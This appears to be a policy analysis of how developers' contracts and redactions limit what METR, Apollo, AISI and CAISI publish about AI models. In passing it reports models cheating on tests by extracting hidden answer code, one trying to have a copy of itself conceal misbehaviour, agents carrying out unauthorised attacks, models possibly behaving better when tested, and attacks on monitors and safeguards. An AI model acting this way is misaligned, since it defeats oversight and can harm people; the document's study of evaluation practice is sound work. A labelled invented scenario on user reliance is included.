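OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 for confidentiality and factual accuracy before METR published it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists it among several reports published after such a review. OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors but called them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

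Under the excerpted terms, an evaluator could publish its work for research purposes if OpenAI first approved in writing. Confidential information included the company's unreleased models, everything those models produced, and anything the evaluator discovered by using them. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an evaluator needed OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

A model counted as unreleased if the public did not have that version on the planned publication date. Evaluators often need versions that will never be released, such as the "helpful only" models AISI asks for. Results from such a version would stay confidential even after the public version launched, unless OpenAI agreed to release them. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

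The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If an institute's agreement had a similar clause, Parliament or Congress could override a developer's objections by requiring the institute to publish. Without such a law, the institute would have to follow the agreement's limits on publication.

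METR began its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR (2026) put the same note on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and explained in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding: OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

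METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol included findings unfavourable to OpenAI. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made the model's abilities very hard to measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also reported that OpenAI had recorded the model trying to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

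OpenAI approved all of this, so publication review does not always remove bad news about human oversight. The case is weaker evidence about findings that a company wants to hide, because OpenAI had volunteered some of the incidents and METR presented them partly as a reassuring sign that the company could catch misbehaviour. METR may well be right, but an evaluator who knows that the company's lawyers will read a draft may also soften the wording beforehand. METR's assurance that the review changed nothing does not rule that out.

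An evaluator can avoid the developer's review by giving up the access the developer provides. METR assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without their developer's involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Reviewing reports with passages removed

Anthropic publishes reports explaining why it considers the risks from its models acceptable, but removes some passages. METR reads a fuller version and publishes a review, in which it can say whether the missing passages matter even if it cannot reveal them.

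In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It worried most that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved better because of them. Anthropic revised the report while METR was working on its review. METR reviewed both versions, listed the differences between its two reviews, and recommended reading its review of the original.

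Anthropic redacted five passages in the report, and METR commented on the reason given for each. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR agreed with this for most of that material, but said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR thought that disclosing the five passages would harm Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it had a reservation about one of them. These comments give some assurance about the redactions to readers who distrust Anthropic but trust METR.

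METR was more critical in its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year.

Between February and March, METR also studied how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report and let it decide which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but the companies "had no editorial control". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This promise is useful because a finding that embarrassed one company could otherwise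 easily be left in a private report.

### The promise of editorial independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". Both companies also planned to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems.

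On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic described one of them as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Whether an auditor may publish its findings depends on its contract.

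The companies were less generous in negotiating those contracts than in their September promises. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, until at least 5 October both companies had wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had apparently progressed.

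The companies worried most that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Either measure could protect real secrets. But an engineer may say less about a product's faults with a colleague from another department in the room, and a ban on working at two companies would shrink an already small pool of experts.

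Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

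Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for technical mistakes, which a new evaluator is more likely to make. But a new evaluator also has the most to gain from pleasing the company, and requiring its approval lets the company block sound criticism as well as mistaken criticism. Anthropic could instead correct mistakes by publishing a reply.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR that came much closer to Amodei's promise. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) described them. Six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up any right to veto what they published. It could still require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged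 material and the design of its models. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal what Anthropic had removed.

Anthropic compared this arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The two look similar from day to day, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

### The evidence missing from METR's autumn reports

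METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the following three weeks, so readers could see how much an evaluator with unusually good access was able to tell them.

According to METR's list of publications, the first appeared on 20 October and concerned human oversight. It covered the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not see those examples to judge how much weaker.

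The other two, published on 5 November, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems build their successors faster than people can check the work, people may lose the chance to correct mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

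In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which left readers with little evidence for judging the estimate themselves. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

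Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work, a far broader category than those it had announced three weeks earlier. METR had started in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

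METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger loss for readers, who have to rely on METR's judgement in choosing between interpretations as well as on its honesty. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, an honest summary would have been nearly as good as the data.

METR was able to correct a misleading impression left by Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor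 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The public statement was not false, so only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a conclusion the company is very unlikely to have welcomed.

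These cases suggest that a developer can let evaluators publish unwelcome conclusions while withholding much of the evidence behind them. The conclusions are then only as credible as the evaluator. METR is in a better position than most, because it takes no money from the companies for this work and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A less well-known evaluator might not be believed if it published the same conclusions.

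### Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes their terms and plans at length. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and set its own priorities within that run.

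Apollo was the most explicit about publication. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This forbids the most obvious abuse but is hard to enforce, because embarrassing numbers are often also confidential and OpenAI would only have to cite confidentiality.

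Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects readers from gossip and OpenAI from one employee's mistake. An engineer's remark can still help Apollo decide where to look, but if Apollo finds no other proof, OpenAI can keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it.

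Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's account, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

| Arrangement | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of agents at four developers, early 2026 | Choose which of its non-public evidence appeared | Whether the missing evidence was important |
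| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the report, and block risk conclusions that rested on non-public information | That OpenAI had reviewed the report and held this right |
| METR's access to Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Require redactions in narrow categories, with no veto | Whether each redaction was justified |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
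| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, and refuse to confirm employees' accounts | How redactions and refusals limited the conclusions |

An evaluator's right to disclose redactions may benefit the public more than tighter limits on what a company can redact. Readers have no reason to ask about a paragraph removed in secret, but if the evaluator reports that the company removed ten, a journalist or a parliamentary committee can ask why. Disclosure also makes each cut riskier for the company, which should discourage unnecessary ones.

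### An invented finding about users' reliance

The following example, in which the company, evaluator and numbers are invented, illustrates what Apollo's terms would do to an unwelcome finding about human influence. An evaluator working inside a chatbot company on the same terms wants to know whether users are handing over important decisions to the chatbot, and whether the company's choices encourage this.

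After four months the evaluator has four pieces of evidence:

- In its own survey of 1,000 users, 28% had made a decision about work, money or a relationship mainly on the chatbot's advice in the past month.
- In the company's records, the share of conversations in which subscribers asked the chatbot to decide something for them rose from 8% to 19% in a year.
- In an internal experiment, the company had trained one version of the chatbot to give replies that made people return the next day. Users of that version asked it to make decisions 40% more often than other users did.
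- A product manager told the evaluator that senior staff had seen this result before the launch and had gone ahead because subscriptions rose.

The evaluator's draft bluntly concludes that the company knowingly trained its chatbot in a way that made users more dependent on it. The company cannot object on the grounds that the conclusion is unfavourable, so it goes through the evidence.

The survey used the public product and the evaluator's own questions, so it contains nothing confidential for the company to remove. The company does ask the evaluator to redact the training method, the size of its effect, and the subscriber figures, which competitors would like to see. The evaluator agrees that these are confidential. The company also declines to confirm the product manager's account. The evaluator looks for an email or meeting note that would prove it and finds none.

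| Evidence | In the draft | In the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of users | 28% made an important decision mainly on the chatbot's advice | The same |
| Subscribers' conversations | Requests to decide rose from 8% to 19% | Requests to decide became more common |
| Internal experiment | Training for return visits raised such requests by 40% | A training choice increased reliance |
| Product manager's account | Senior staff knew before the launch | The company declined to confirm an employee's account of the launch |

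The summary that reaches the public might read as follows:

> Many users rely on the chatbot for important decisions, and this became more common during the year. One of the company's training choices contributed. At the company's request we have left out the method and the size of its effect, so readers cannot judge how much it mattered. The company declined to confirm an employee's account of the decision to launch, so we draw no conclusion about what it knew.

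Users still learn from the report that the chatbot encourages reliance and that the company's training is partly responsible. A committee of MPs would know to ask about the launch. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval for publication, a company could have blocked the report entirely.

But the report no longer includes the accusation that the company knew. It also leaves out how much the training raised reliance, and a 40% increase would call for a very different response than a 2% increase. A regulator deciding whether to act, or a parent deciding whether to let a teenager use the chatbot, would want that number most.

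Readers might infer from the missing figure that training had a large effect, since a company whose training had hardly any effect would be glad to publish the figure. This inference works only if companies usually release harmless figures. If they redact nearly everything about training, as a company worried about competitors might, readers can infer very little from the omission.

The evaluator could get around some of the redactions by running its own experiment on the public chatbot. For example, it could pay some people to use the chatbot every day and others to stay off it, then compare the two groups. It could publish the whole result because none of the data would belong to the company. It still wouldn't know which part of the training caused the effect or what the managers knew.

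The example also assumes that the company agreed to the study. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use, so they would not cover a study of users' reliance, even if the assessors could publish freely.

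## What the British and American institutes have published and withheld

AISI and CAISI have disclosed much less about their access terms than METR and Apollo have, so their publications are the best evidence of whether dependence on developers makes them hold back unwelcome findings. If it does, such findings about companies that grant access should be rare, or published late or without the company's name.

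### AISI's public reports

AISI published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. Many announce grants, partnerships or software for other testers. The table lists the main posts that report how AI models behave. It relies on AISI's short descriptions and on press coverage. "Unclear" means these sources do not establish whether AISI had access to the model before release.

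| Date | What AISI examined | Company named? | Unfavourable? | Access before release? | Influence or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the US institute | Anthropic | AISI's description gives no verdict | Yes | Neither |
| December 2024 | o1, with the US institute | OpenAI | AISI's description gives no verdict | Yes | Neither |
| September 2025 | Safeguards at two developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes, after repairs | Yes | Neither |
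| November 2025 | Whether three Claude models act against their developer's intentions | Anthropic | AISI's description gives no verdict | Yes, for one model | Oversight |
| December 2025 | Two years of tests (*Frontier AI Trends Report*) | Not in press coverage | Yes | Unclear | Partly oversight |
| April 2026 | Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | A warning the company shared | Yes | Neither |
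| Spring 2026 | Hacking ability of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | A warning about ability | Unclear | Neither |
| July 2026 | Cheating by models during hacking tests | Not in AISI's description | Yes | Unclear | Oversight |
| Late summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Yes | Unclear | Oversight |
| September 2026 | Unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | OpenAI | Yes | Unclear | Oversight |
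| 2024 to 2026 | Five posts on human influence | Not in AISI's descriptions | Partly | Unclear | Influence |

The reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are the strongest evidence against the idea that AISI keeps quiet to protect its access. Each presents a finding about human oversight and names a company whose next model AISI wants to test. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI added that the model did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, a comparison that competitors could use to sell against OpenAI.

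The Mythos 5 report is weaker evidence, because AISI had little choice about publishing it. The agents had acted against real people and organisations during AISI's own tests, so hiding the incident would have risked a scandal much worse than a dispute with Anthropic. AISI also had its own mistakes to explain, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its testing systems. But it went further than it had to when it published a second investigation, on 23 October, into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Less than two weeks earlier, news had come that American developers could share unreleased models with AISI again.

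Nobody forced AISI to run the GPT-6 Astra simulations, and it could have sent the results to OpenAI and left it there.

AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic had already decided against a general release because it feared that people would use Mythos to attack computer networks, so AISI's finding that the model was much better at hacking supported the company's account. The quick publication is therefore little evidence of what AISI would do with a result that Anthropic disputed.

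The adverse findings in the table that name American models concern Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have described the closest work with AISI. None of AISI's titles or short descriptions mentions Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok or Meta's Llama models. An institute that worried only about losing access would feel free to criticise companies that give it little, and the minister's July list of developers granting pre-deployment access left out Meta and xAI.

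This pattern may exist because testers find more faults in the models they can examine most closely, and these two companies make some of the most capable models. AISI may also hope to gain access that it does not yet have. Whatever the reason, the pattern gives developers a bad incentive, since a company that grants access can expect more embarrassing reports than one that refuses it.

### Findings without company names

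The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarised its results for AI systems as a group, without naming any. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Protection varied widely between systems.

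Naming the systems with weak protection would help a hospital choose a chatbot, but it would also help criminals, which is a respectable reason to leave the names out. When The New York Times watched AISI staff trick a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax, it agreed not to identify the system for safety reasons. AISI could name a company once the company had repaired the fault, as the company accounts of September 2025 did, but a general weakness in safeguards may never be fully repaired.

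Names do reach the public in other ways. The same article reported that AISI's staff had broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. AISI let a reporter into the room, which suggests that it does not fear all public criticism of its partners.

AISI has published less about companies' effects on their users. Five of its posts are labelled "Human Influence", and none of their titles or descriptions mentions a company. The full papers may list the models used, as academic papers usually do, but AISI has not presented any of this work as a finding about one company's product.

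One innocent explanation is that an experiment on how a question's phrasing changes a chatbot's tendency to flatter is about a habit many models share, so singling out one brand could mislead readers. Hacking scores are different because officials need to know which new model has crossed a threshold. But AISI could also rank products by how far they shift opinions or how often they deceive users about being human, which consumers would find useful. It might not need developers' cooperation to do so, since many of these studies can use products already on sale.

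The New York Times also reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. Without that information, AISI could measure a chatbot's influence but would struggle to trace it to a decision by the company.

AISI has published more on oversight, which has become one of its main public subjects even though it depends on developers. In May 2026 it reported on how well today's methods of overseeing AI would work as models improve. In July it described attacks by its staff on the monitors that leading companies use internally. That work requires a company's consent.

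### CAISI's reports on Chinese and American models

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By the end of that month, five were public, or about one in eight. Two were joint tests with AISI in 2024, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other three covered models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and included an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model published that May. The public share may be somewhat higher, because the announcement did not define an evaluation and one report covered several models.

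CAISI's known reports since Secretary Lutnick renamed it in 2025 all assess Chinese models.

| Date | Model | Finding | How CAISI got the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Significant security weaknesses | Anyone could download it |
| November 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release | Anyone could download it |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | Anyone could download it |
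| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Helped with hacking tasks and answered more dangerous biology questions than American models | Anyone could download it |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with AISI | Well behind the best American models at hacking | Used the hosted model after release |

None of these reports depended on a developer's goodwill. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software step by step. CAISI published how the model behaved in each kind of test and described its methods over 21 pages.

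The report also includes American models for comparison. On a test of building attacks against the software inside the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. To compare safeguards, it tested the public versions and found that the American models answered dangerous biology questions far less often than GLM-5.2.

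This reflects well on the American companies, whose models come across as more capable and better protected than a Chinese competitor. A high hacking score looks like national strength here, but it could just as easily have been the headline of a warning about Mythos Preview. Since its renaming, CAISI has published no comparable report on the faults of a single American model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also names Kimi K3 but not the U.S. models it is compared with. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while unnamed models did so in six and seven.

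The Chinese models are easier to write about because they are open. Any laboratory can download them and check CAISI's work, no contract restricts what CAISI may reveal, and the company cannot retaliate by withholding a model it has already given away. The contrast could mean that dependence on access discourages criticism, but political loyalty could also explain it. An agency whose job is to promote American AI would publish unflattering reports about Chinese products whether or not it needed anything from American companies.

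Meta is an American company on which CAISI does not depend. It was not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026, and it has released models that anyone can download. If CAISI feared only losing access, it could have examined Meta's models as it examined DeepSeek's, but its public reports include no such study. This is only a hint that access is not CAISI's main concern, since a small staff might reasonably give priority to stronger models.

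### The June 2026 halt

CAISI's public record was already shrinking by then. Within a week of announcing the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link first produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site.

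On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a framework under which companies could volunteer their models to the government up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details, which came from unnamed sources. The directive came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons.

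Some officials also told the Journal that the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a debate in Washington over who should assess advanced AI.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again. His letter, in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the classified process that was replacing public reports. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency to develop this process to measure models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd made a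 commercial case for openness, arguing that public findings help American companies compete and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. The letter did not ask for adverse findings about American products.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, a month after the reported halt, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The instruction may have exempted Chinese models, or officials may have approved these two reports individually. Either way, the halt affected reports on American models more than those on Chinese models.

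Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Some work still came out through industry. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions to help government agencies judge AI risks in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Publishing a benchmark does not show the public how any particular model did in CAISI's tests.

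### The White House takes a closer hold

The Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House, which extended an earlier arrangement. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. The three senior CAISI officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. If the plan goes ahead, the three officials will report to one of the people who reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing.

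Nobody at CAISI was in a strong position to object. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that in April the administration abandoned its choice of a former Anthropic researcher as director. The Associated Press wrote that the new director lasted only days and that a successor resigned within months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

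The White House has also withheld its rules for testing. On 3 August it announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it had not released the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

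Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the framework's rules or follows them, which makes the institutes harder to judge. CAISI may be silent because the framework promised companies confidentiality in return for early access, or because officials chose not to publish.

The White House also influenced what AISI could examine by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. News that the administration had dropped this request came on 11 October. Two days earlier, according to The Straits Times, the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The timing suggests a general change of attitude towards oversight. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the reversal.

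The request gave AISI a reason to fear offending the US government as well as developers. If AISI published a damaging report on an American company, officials who see that company as a national asset could ask it and its competitors to withhold their next models, even if the company itself did not retaliate. There is no public evidence that the request had this motive, but an official who wanted to punish AISI would now know that a request is enough to get models withheld.

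### Competing explanations for the silence

Developers, politicians, security agencies and narrow mandates could all keep findings out of public view. These explanations overlap, and their relative importance differs between Britain and the United States.

Fear of developers explains little of what happened in the United States. No report suggests that a company asked for the June halt. OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened only a week earlier, and it later asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to the Associated Press. A company can want a well-funded CAISI and still be glad when a particular report stays private, so OpenAI's support does not show that developers object to the silence. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests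 undermines trust in its oversight of AI. On that view, industry could influence CAISI through the White House without threatening to withdraw access to its models.

In Britain, fear of developers fits the anonymised findings on human influence better than it fits AISI's work on oversight. AISI has twice reported that a leading developer's newest agents attempted attacks nobody had authorised. An institute afraid of developers would have blurred those results. It might still be bolder about oversight than about influence, because officials, customers and developers all accept that agents should not attack strangers. They have no such agreement on how persuasive a chatbot may be, so a dispute over a persuasion finding that was not anonymised would be harder to win. An institute could avoid that dispute even if it had no fear of losing access.

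Government control explains the American record much more directly. Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who ordered CAISI to stop publishing. Lutnick had also invited Cairncross to help manage the center, and Cairncross's office later refused to release documents about the testing rules. A legal right of access to every model in the country would not have prevented any of this, because officials could still have ordered CAISI to keep its findings secret. Protecting publication from politicians would require something else, such as a legal duty to publish or a director whom the White House cannot easily remove.

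Officials cited national security, which is a legitimate concern. A detailed account of how Mythos breaks into networks could help criminals imitate it, and CAISI sometimes tests unreleased models with their safeguards removed, in classified settings. Security can justify withholding methods, prompts and the weaknesses testers found, but it is a poor reason to hide how many American models CAISI has tested or whether each company fixed the faults it was told about.

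The reports on Chinese models are also hard to reconcile with the security explanation. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help build software attacks without refusing, although anyone could download the model and nobody could recall it. It published the hacking scores of three American models in the same document. AISI published its Mythos findings within a week, while the model was still under restricted release. So both governments have at times judged general results about dangerous abilities safe to publish. Officials might justify the reports on Chinese models by saying that the models were already public and that readers needed the warning. Both reasons also apply to American models once they go on sale.

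The institutes' mandates changed in 2025, and the American change explains why CAISI has published nothing on human influence. Mitchell recounts that when Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and gave CAISI the task of evaluating and enhancing American innovation. Under those instructions, its staff would have had to justify any study of whether American chatbots make their users dependent.

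The change to the British institute's remit had less effect than its new name suggested. Ministers dropped bias from AISI's scope in February 2025 and put security first, but four of its five posts on human influence came out later. AISI set out its approach to the risk of losing control of AI a month after the change, and much of its work on oversight followed. The New York Times listed manipulation of human behaviour among the main risks AISI still studied in 2026. The narrower remit might explain why AISI does not test chatbots for discrimination, but not why it names no company when it describes the results of its persuasion research.

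### What a list of publications leaves out

A publication record contains only the studies that someone chose to run and release. The reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show that AISI will publish some unwelcome findings, but outsiders cannot tell whether it publishes the worst ones because they do not know what else it found. They also cannot compare a published text with its first draft to see whether the wording was softened or a company's name removed.

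Gaps are just as hard to interpret. AISI's list to 26 October includes no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, and journalists found out why. Without their reporting, a reader might have guessed that AISI had tested the model and shelved the results, had found nothing interesting, or had been busy with other work, since the list would have looked the same in each case.

Small numbers make the problem worse, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an institute has completed 40 evaluations, and eight of them contain a finding that the developer would hate to see in print. The institute publishes five of the 40, choosing at random and ignoring what they contain. The chance that none of the eight is among the five is

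(32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.31.

If an institute had no fear of upsetting developers and chose which reports to publish at random, it would still appear to have published nothing unwelcome nearly a third of the time. Real institutes do not choose at random, and CAISI's reports since 2025 all concern Chinese models. But even a suspicious pattern in five reports is weak evidence when 35 or more remain unpublished.

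If the same institute published 20 of its 40 evaluations at random, the chance of missing all eight with unwelcome findings would fall to about 0.2%. If none appeared, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and critics could fairly ask who had removed them. AISI and CAISI could make their silence easier to judge, without revealing secret results, by publishing how many evaluations they had finished for each company, the subjects covered, and how many reports they had kept private, with a general reason for each.

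## Whether findings about human influence need developers' cooperation

The threat of losing access can deter an institute from running or publishing a study only if the institute has something to lose by doing so. Anyone can test a chatbot that is sold to the public, but the developer holds its unreleased models, records of users' conversations and records of how its own staff use AI, so an institute has to ask for them.

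### Tests on public models

AISI and the University of Oxford have shown that researchers can learn a lot about persuasion without inside access to a company. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy position. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned AI or human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

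The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters, and the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
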